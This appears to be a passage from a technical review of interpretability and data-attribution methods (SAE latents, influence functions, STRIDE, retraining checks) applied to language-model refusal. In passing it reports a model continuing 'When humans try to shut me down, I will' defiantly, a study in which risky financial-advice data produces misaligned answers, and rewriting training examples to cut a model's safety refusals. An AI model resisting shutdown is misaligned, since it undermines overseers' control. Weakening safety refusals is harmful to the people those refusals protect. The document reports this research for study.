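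They trained an SAE with 12,288 latents on layer 10 of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. They then measured each latent's activation at the end of the user's turn on 11,000 prompts and kept the 75 whose average differed by more than 0.1 between the two kinds of prompt. Of these, 25 were more active on harmful prompts and 50 on harmless ones.

The cut-off makes the regression small enough to read, but in a larger dictionary the same cut-off could exclude latents that have split. It would also drop any latent that affects refusal equally on both kinds of prompt.

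GPT-5.4-mini wrote a label for each latent. Two researchers scored 25 of the labels, with an average of 0.76 out of 1 and substantial agreement. Some latents had no coherent meaning. Latent 1636, for instance, was active on harmful prompts about conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, and on harmless prompts asking for the subject line of a corporate email.

### How well the regression predicts refusal

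Let $X$ hold the 75 latents' values on $n$ prompts, and let $Y$ hold the log-probability that the model begins its response with "I can't". This phrase covers about 88% of the model's refusals. Ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights, gives

$$W = U^{-1} X^\top Y, \qquad U = X^\top X + \lambda I$$

Habibi and colleagues predict a refusal when the estimated log-probability is above a threshold. They compare the accuracy of these predictions on new prompts with the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome.

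| Prompts | Number | Regression | Always guessing the common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless | 5,000 | 69.6% | 68.0% |
| Harmful only | 5,326 | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| Harmful only, half of them refused | 3,986 | 63.9% | 50.0% |

On the 1,000 mixed prompts, the regression is only 1.6 points more accurate than guessing, a difference of about 16 prompts. A much simpler rule, predicting a refusal for every harmful prompt and for no harmless ones, would do better. It would be right about 81% of the time, since the model refused 62.7% of the harmful prompts and 1.2% of the harmless ones.

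The harmful-only results are more encouraging because they show that the latents contain some information about which harmful requests the model refuses. But this doesn't show that the latents are features of the model, because Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs were only 3–8% worse than fully trained ones at classifying text with small groups of latents.

### Reading the weights

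Most of the largest weights are negative, even for latents that respond to harmful content. Habibi and colleagues interpret a negative weight as a push towards compliance and conclude that the model fails to refuse certain kinds of request.

However, their regression has no intercept, which can also make a weight negative. The log-probabilities are around −28, and the weights have to account for that low baseline. Suppose the log-probability averages −20 when a latent has the value 1 and −30 when it is inactive. The latent is then associated with more refusal. Ignoring the penalty, a regression with an intercept would give it a weight of +10, but without an intercept its weight is −20.

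A negative weight therefore needs support from the raw data. The data support the negative weight of latent 2286, which responds to requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups. The model refused 32.0% of the 50 prompts on which this latent was most active, compared with 42.9% overall. Latent 7575 has the largest positive weight on the unbalanced harmful-only prompts, although its activation is associated with less refusal. Habibi and colleagues think this weight mostly corrects for the other weights.

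Latent 1636 has a single weight, −1.90, that covers both conspiracy theories and office emails. This weight may reflect the emails more than the conspiracy theories, since the model has no reason to refuse office emails.

Even a well-fitted weight can differ greatly from the effect of changing the latent. Guo and colleagues fitted probes to single latents and chose those with the largest coefficients. These coefficients were typically more than 100 times the measured effect of a small amount of steering.

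### How one training pair changes the weights

To score a training pair, which consists of a prompt and a response, Habibi and colleagues take one gradient step on it and run the evaluation prompts again. The step can change the latents' values by $\Delta X$ and the refusal log-probabilities by $\Delta Y$. They measure the change in the model's activations directly and convert it into $\Delta X$ with the encoder rows of the latents that were already active. To a first approximation, the weights change by

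$$\Delta W \approx U^{-1}\bigl(\Delta X^\top Y + X^\top \Delta Y - \Delta U\, W\bigr), \qquad \Delta U = \Delta X^\top X + X^\top \Delta X$$

The term with $\Delta Y$ is the effect of changed outputs, and the other two terms are the effect of changed activations.

For example, if there is one latent and two prompts, with $X = (1, 2)$, $Y = (-6, -7)$ and $\lambda = 5$, then $U = 10$ and $W = -2$. If a gradient step raises the latent from 1 to 1.1 on the first prompt and raises the log-probabilities on the two prompts by 1 and 0.5, the changed outputs add $2/10 = 0.20$ to the weight. The changed activations add $(-0.6 + 0.4)/10 = -0.02$. This gives an estimated new weight of −1.82, and refitting the regression gives −1.81.

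Habibi and colleagues combine the changes into one score per training pair, $\Delta W \cdot W$, which is positive when the pair strengthens the existing weights and negative when it weakens them. In this example the score is $0.18 \times (-2) = -0.36$, even though the step made refusal more likely on both prompts, so the score's sign doesn't show whether a pair pushes the model towards refusal.

The method was applied to 200 pairs: 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 harmless requests with helpful answers. Both kinds of pair changed latent 2286's activation by similar amounts, but the refusals raised the log-probability of refusing by a larger amount, so they had a larger effect on the latent's weight. An ordinary influence score would not separate the effect on activation from the effect on weight.

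Individual pairs also affected latents with no obvious connection to their content. One pair contained a refusal to write a story about killing a warthog. It had an unusually large effect on a latent for violent scenes, 2.9 standard deviations from the average across pairs. Its effects on latents for religious groups and copyright permission were about 2 standard deviations from the average. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, chance alone would put three or four of the 75 latents at least 2 standard deviations from the average, so only the effect on the violence latent stands out clearly.

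### Retraining without the flagged pairs

Habibi and colleagues used the scores to remove training pairs in two ways, then fine-tuned the model on the rest. One was an automatic rule that compared each pair's total score with the median for the opposite type and removed 86 pairs. The rule treated a high score as a push towards refusal, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

For the other version, two of the researchers read the ten most affected latents for 48 of the refusal pairs and removed 34 pairs in which no relevant latent moved in the expected direction. Agreement between the two was moderate.

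Another language model judged the responses to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The counts in the table follow from the reported precision and recall.

| Training data | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74 | 4 | 85.0% |
| All 200 pairs | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
| 86 pairs removed by rule | 96 | 36 | 80.0% |
| 34 pairs removed after reading | 96 | 28 | 84.0% |

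The best version scored 4.5 percentage points, or nine prompts, higher than training on all the pairs. The model was still slightly less accurate than before fine-tuning, although it refused harmful requests far more often. On a larger test of 5,000 prompts, which used the probability of "I can't" instead of a judge, the gain was 2.4 points.

The gain may not be due to the scores. All 34 pairs removed by hand were refusals, which reduced the share of refusals in the training data from 50% to 40%. Training on fewer refusals would probably make the model refuse fewer harmless requests anyway, and that would account for the entire gain. The automatic rule left the share at 46% and had little effect.

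Removing 34 refusal pairs at random would test this, but Habibi and colleagues didn't run that control, which they say is needed. They also trained each version only once and used some of the evaluation prompts to select the pairs.

### Choosing between the two methods

Yu and colleagues explain the loss on one answer, while Habibi and colleagues explain a general tendency across thousands of prompts.

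| | Yu and colleagues | Habibi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the user learns | which latents in a training example carry its influence on one answer | how a training example changes the link between each latent and refusal |
| Main assumption | the model behaves the same with the SAE inserted | a linear regression on 75 latents describes the behaviour |
| Latents covered | all those active on the training example | those that separate harmful from harmless prompts |
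| Work per training example | two backward passes, once $s$ is known | one gradient step and a new run of every evaluation prompt |
| Test by retraining | none | one small test without a random control |

Yu and colleagues' method is better for explaining a particular answer when nobody knows which latents are involved. As with test attribution, researchers should group split latents before averaging their scores.

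Habibi and colleagues' method suits a small fine-tuning set and a behaviour that is easy to measure. With 5,000 evaluation prompts, even 200 training pairs require a million runs of the model, so the method would be impractical for a large training set. It is worth using only if the regression clearly beats a simple baseline, because otherwise a change in the regression's weights is weak evidence of a change in the model.

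## Checking an attribution

Researchers can use several checks to test a claim that a latent caused a response, or that the model learned the behaviour from certain documents. The checks below are ordered roughly by how much compute they need, from a few extra runs of the model to retraining it many times.

### Ablating a sample of latents

A first-order score estimates the effect of ablating a latent, so the quickest check is to ablate some latents and compare the measured effects with the scores. About 50 latents per response should be enough, drawn from the whole range of scores, because a sample of only the top latents would miss any that have a large effect but a low score. The scores fail the check if they barely correlate with the measured effects, if many have the wrong sign, or if ablating the top latents has no more effect than ablating the rest.

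A latent may have a large effect only because it was strongly active, so the comparison needs matched controls. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) predicted from the weights alone which output token a latent would promote, then set the latent to zero where it was active. They paired it with a control latent from the same layer that had a matched norm, was active at the same position, and had weights that favoured no coherent group of tokens. In 16 sets of tests on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, removing the chosen latent had a larger effect than removing the control in 88–100% of pairs.

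### Steering against random latents

Steering tests whether a latent can change new responses. The researcher steers with the chosen latent and with random ones from the same layer, all at the same strength, and has a model grade the outputs without being told which latent produced each. A latent with no special effect would come first out of 20 about 5% of the time, so each chosen latent needs to be compared with at least 19 random ones. If the chosen latent was the best of 100 candidates, a fair comparison is with the best of 100 random latents.

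The latent fails if random ones change the behaviour about as much, or if it works only at strengths that make the text incoherent.

### Testing labels on fresh text

Korznikov and colleagues used a typical label test. A language model read up to 15 texts that strongly activated a latent and described what they had in common. A second model then used the description to sort 100 texts, half of which activated the latent.

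A balanced test, which uses equal numbers of texts that do and don't activate the latent, can make a label look more accurate than it is on ordinary text. Suppose a label matches 90% of the texts that activate a latent and 10% of those that don't, which gives it a score of 90%. If only 1% of ordinary texts activate the latent, then out of 10,000 texts the label matches 90 that activate it and 990 that don't, so only one match in 12 is correct.

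Random texts on which the latent is inactive are also easy to rule out. A harder test adds texts that fit the label but use different wording, and texts that share words with the top examples but mean something else. The label fails if the latent is often inactive on the first kind, perhaps because of absorption, or often active on the second. Even an accurate label only describes when a latent is active. Liu and Deng point out that it doesn't specify how removing the latent changes the model's computation.

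### Good labels from random networks

Heap and colleagues scored latents' labels with a test called fuzzing, in which a language model reads texts with some tokens marked and judges from the label whether the marked tokens activate the latent. In larger models, labels from random networks scored about as well as labels from trained ones. To make sure that the test could fail, Heap and colleagues also replaced each token's embedding with new random noise each time it appeared, and scores fell to near chance. The labels therefore reflect real regularities in the text, which the network need not have learned.

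One possible reason is that the input already has a sparse structure, which random weights preserve. If $x$ is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = \sum_j a_j\,(W f_j)$$

This is a sum with the same strengths $a_j$ but new directions, which an SAE might recover just as well. Toy experiments suggested that random networks may also make their inputs sparser, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

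Karvonen and colleagues replied with tests based on known concepts. On most of these tests, including finding latents for a concept and removing misleading correlations, SAEs on a trained Pythia model clearly beat those on a random one. The random model's SAEs did better on targeted probe perturbation, which measures whether removing the latents for one concept leaves others intact. Karvonen and colleagues warn that such comparisons can mislead, because even ordinary probes do much worse on random models. Heap and colleagues leave open whether SAEs learn more from trained models and claim only that average label scores fail to show it.

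Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs raise a similar doubt, but the ones that nearly matched ordinary SAEs could still adjust their decoder directions. Those directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A direction at that limit has a component of length 0.6 perpendicular to its starting point, which leaves plenty of room to move towards a real feature. Scores for editing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62 when decoder directions were completely fixed. Only about 30% of latents had label scores above 0.7 when encoder rows were fixed. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs.

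If resources allow, a researcher can train an SAE on a randomised copy of the model, label its latents the same way, and count only the difference in scores between the two SAEs as evidence of learning. Latents that respond to many different words with a shared meaning deserve more trust than those that respond to only one token.

### Repeating with another width or seed

If an SAE of another width is already available, this check takes only one more scoring run. Training a new SAE takes more compute. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor for each of theirs.

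Training one more SAE with a new seed is a fairly good way to check whether a latent is stable across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in about 75% of the others on average, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. GPT-5 could also tell stable latents from unstable ones with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the unstable latents' descriptions but only 11% of the stable ones'.

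An attribution fails this check if no latent or group of latents in the other SAE receives a similar share of the credit.

### Comparing with plain baselines

A complicated attribution method should find something that simpler methods miss. The natural baseline is a supervised probe for a test response, and a ranking by shared words or text-embedding similarity for training data.

Word overlap is a strong baseline for attribution methods. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) used several methods to choose 1,000 of 100,000 training examples for each of 66 tasks, then fine-tuned a small Qwen model on them. The average score was 43.0 with random examples, 49.5 with TF-IDF, which counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, and 49.5 to 49.9 with four attribution methods.

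Shared words can also make a weak attribution look interesting. OLMo 2 7B continued "When humans try to shut me down, I will" with a defiant answer, which Dagli and colleagues' method traced to advice for federal contractors during a US government shutdown. The simplest explanation for the match is the word "shutdown", and only retraining could show that the document affected the answer.

However, a method can find similar text without finding what affected the model. Dagli and colleagues planted copies of maths problems in a fine-tuning set. AirRep, which scores examples with a trained text encoder, found 90% of the copies for problems the model had memorised and 94% for those it hadn't, so it was detecting duplicates whether or not they had changed the model.

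In other cases the simple method works clearly better than attribution. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. The model trained on all of them gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. They then removed half the data and retrained. The rate fell to 13.9% when they chose the examples to remove at random, 12.2% when they used EK-FAC influence scores, 2.7% with a linear probe and zero with a language model's judgement. An attribution fails this check if a baseline picks much the same examples, or if removing the baseline's picks changes the model at least as much as removing the attribution's picks.

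### Retraining against random removal

To measure how much the behaviour changes by chance, the researcher repeats the retraining test with several random sets of training examples. These sets should be the same size as the selected set, with examples of similar length and subject, and every run should use the same starting model and training order. The attribution fails if the result for the selected set falls within the range of results for the random sets.

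A removal test can fail even when the ranking is good. Rosser and Lee also studied the general habits that OLMo 3 picks up when it learns to act as an assistant, such as using bold text or presenting both sides of an issue. Except for refusal, removing the top-ranked 10% or 25% of examples for a habit usually worked no better than removing random examples. Many of the habits appeared even when the model trained only on coding problems. Rosser and Lee suspect that training moves the model towards an assistant persona it already has, in which case no small set of examples is responsible.

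### The linear datamodelling score

One retraining test checks one set of examples. The linear datamodelling score (LDS) checks scores across many sets:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data and train a model on each.
2. Measure each model's loss on a test example.
3. Predict each subset's effect by adding up the attribution scores of its members.
4. Compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects, then average over test examples.

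Suppose training examples A, B, C and D have scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0 for lowering the loss on a test response.

| Subset | Predicted effect | Predicted rank | Actual fall in loss | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| A and C | 5 | 2 | 0.20 | 3 |
| B and C | 3 | 3 | 0.30 | 2 |
| C and D | 1 | 4 | 0.10 | 4 |

Two neighbouring subsets are in the wrong order, which gives a correlation of 0.8. A and C might overlap in content, so together they may add less than the sum of their scores. Multiplying every score by 100 would leave the LDS unchanged, because it depends only on the order of the subsets.

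Dagli and colleagues' method, STRIDE, estimates influence from activations, though not from SAE latents. It keeps the model frozen and learns a small correction to its outputs for each of many overlapping subsets of the training data. Each correction uses the model's activations to improve predictions on its own subset while leaving other text alone. For a new response, $y_k$ is how much correction $k$ lowers the loss. STRIDE then looks for example scores $w$ that explain these values:

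$$\min_w\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|y - Mw\|^2 + \lambda\|w\|_1$$

$M_{ki}$ is 1 if example $i$ belongs to subset $k$ and 0 otherwise. The second term pushes most scores to zero, on the assumption that few examples matter for any one response. With this sparsity, about a thousand subsets are enough to score millions of examples.

The table shows the LDS on small language models trained from scratch. The running times are partly extrapolated.

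| Method | 286M | 537M | 897M | 1.38B | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 | 10 |
| AirRep | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | not feasible | 116 |
| LoGRA, based on gradients | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 52 |
| GTE text embeddings | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 | 3 |
| TF-IDF | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 | 8 |

STRIDE scored highest, but its correlation was below 0.2, which is weak, and counting shared words scored about half as high. STRIDE's training also includes a term that rewards additive effects, which the LDS assumes. On fine-tuned models, STRIDE led on two datasets and AirRep on the other two. AirRep's largest lead, 0.461 to 0.400, came from a dataset with only five subsets, very few for a rank correlation.

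### Doubts about influence functions

Much of the doubt about influence functions in language models goes back to *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on small datasets in which some examples seemed obviously relevant, then checked whether influence methods ranked those examples highest. In one test, 8% of the data was harmful requests with harmful answers. For harmful responses from Llama 2, three gradient-based methods ranked a harmful example first at most 7.3% of the time, while simply comparing activations did so 97.7% of the time. The gap was also large on most other tasks, but every method did well on arithmetic problems.

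These tests assume that the examples most like the response are the most influential, which favours a similarity method. Paulo and colleagues' retraining experiments, described earlier, showed that harmfulness and influence can differ. But Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the selected examples, and similarity gave better results on two of three tasks, though they didn't test EK-FAC.

They offer three explanations. First, damping can make the approximate inverse Hessian nearly a multiple of the identity matrix, which removes the curvature information. Second, fine-tuned models may not settle at a clear minimum. Third, changes in weights may not track changes in behaviour. Harmful and harmless data moved Llama's weights equally far, but only the harmful data destroyed its safety training. This last argument is weak, because an influence score depends on the direction of the weight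 change as well as its size.

### Reweighting and rewriting

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested the choice of examples separately from what a researcher does with them. They studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. They ranked fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC and selected the top and bottom 2.5%. They then retrained the model after deleting these examples, doubling their weight or replacing their responses, and did the same with random examples.

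Deleting or doubling the selected responses had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights didn't help. Replacing the responses with abstentions worked much better. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model declined after this replacement.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest influence rewritten | Lowest influence rewritten |
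|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

The models also declined somewhat more questions that they should have answered. On OLMo 2 1B, rewriting examples selected by influence scores worked better than rewriting those selected by several other gradient methods. Selecting examples with a probe for unanswerable questions worked about as well as using influence scores when the new responses encouraged answering, but much worse when they encouraged abstention, perhaps because many of the probe's examples already abstained.

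The results for safety refusals were similar but less consistent. Rewriting the highest-influence examples to encourage compliance cut OLMo 2 7B's score on one safety benchmark from 0.84 to 0.42, while rewriting random examples cut it to 0.63. On another benchmark, the two scores were almost equal, at 0.33 and 0.35.

So influence scores can identify good examples to rewrite to change what a model learns. This doesn't show that the original responses taught the behaviour, because rewriting replaces them. Examples from both ends of the ranking made good targets, and ranking by the absolute value of the score also worked well. The scores may therefore be better for finding relevant examples than for predicting whether those examples help or hurt.

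### The case for small changes

Defenders can reply that deletion tests are too strict. Grosse and colleagues say that influence functions approximate an "infinitesimal version" of the question of what would happen if the training data changed. Removing an example completely is a larger change, and removing thousands is larger still.

In the earlier model that fits a single mean, if a researcher removes a share $p$ of the data, the formula predicts only $1-p$ times the true shift. It therefore misses 2.5% of the shift when $p$ is 2.5% and half of it when $p$ is 50%. *Rescaled Influence Functions* reports that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removals even in logistic regression, especially when a model has at least as many parameters as training examples.

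This defence is only partly convincing. Underestimating every effect by the same factor wouldn't change the ranking, and it can't explain why Luo and colleagues saw effects in the wrong direction after changing 2.5% of the data. During retraining, the model can also learn the same thing from other examples. An example's influence can change sign during training, so a score from the final weights may not describe the whole run. A change small enough for the formula to hold may be too small to measure against the variation between training runs.

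Removal has worked better on narrow fine-tuning sets, including those of Kowal and colleagues. Influence scores are a reasonable way to choose candidates, but estimates of an effect's size should come from retraining.

### What each check can establish

| Check | Rough cost | A pass shows | A pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate a sample | 50 model runs per response | the scores predict the effects of single latents | that the labels are right |
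| Steer against random latents | hundreds of graded responses | the latent can change the behaviour | that it caused the original response |
| Test labels on fresh text | about 100 judgements per latent | when the latent is active | that the model learned or uses the concept |
| Repeat with another width or seed | one scoring run, or about 12 GPU-hours for a new SAE | the result doesn't depend on one dictionary | that the latent is a feature of the model |
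| Compare with plain baselines | minutes to hours | the method adds information | that the extra information is causal |
| Retrain against random removal | several training runs | the selected examples matter as a set | how much each example or latent contributed |
| Compute the LDS | dozens to hundreds of training runs | the scores predict the order of effects across subsets | that the top few examples are right |
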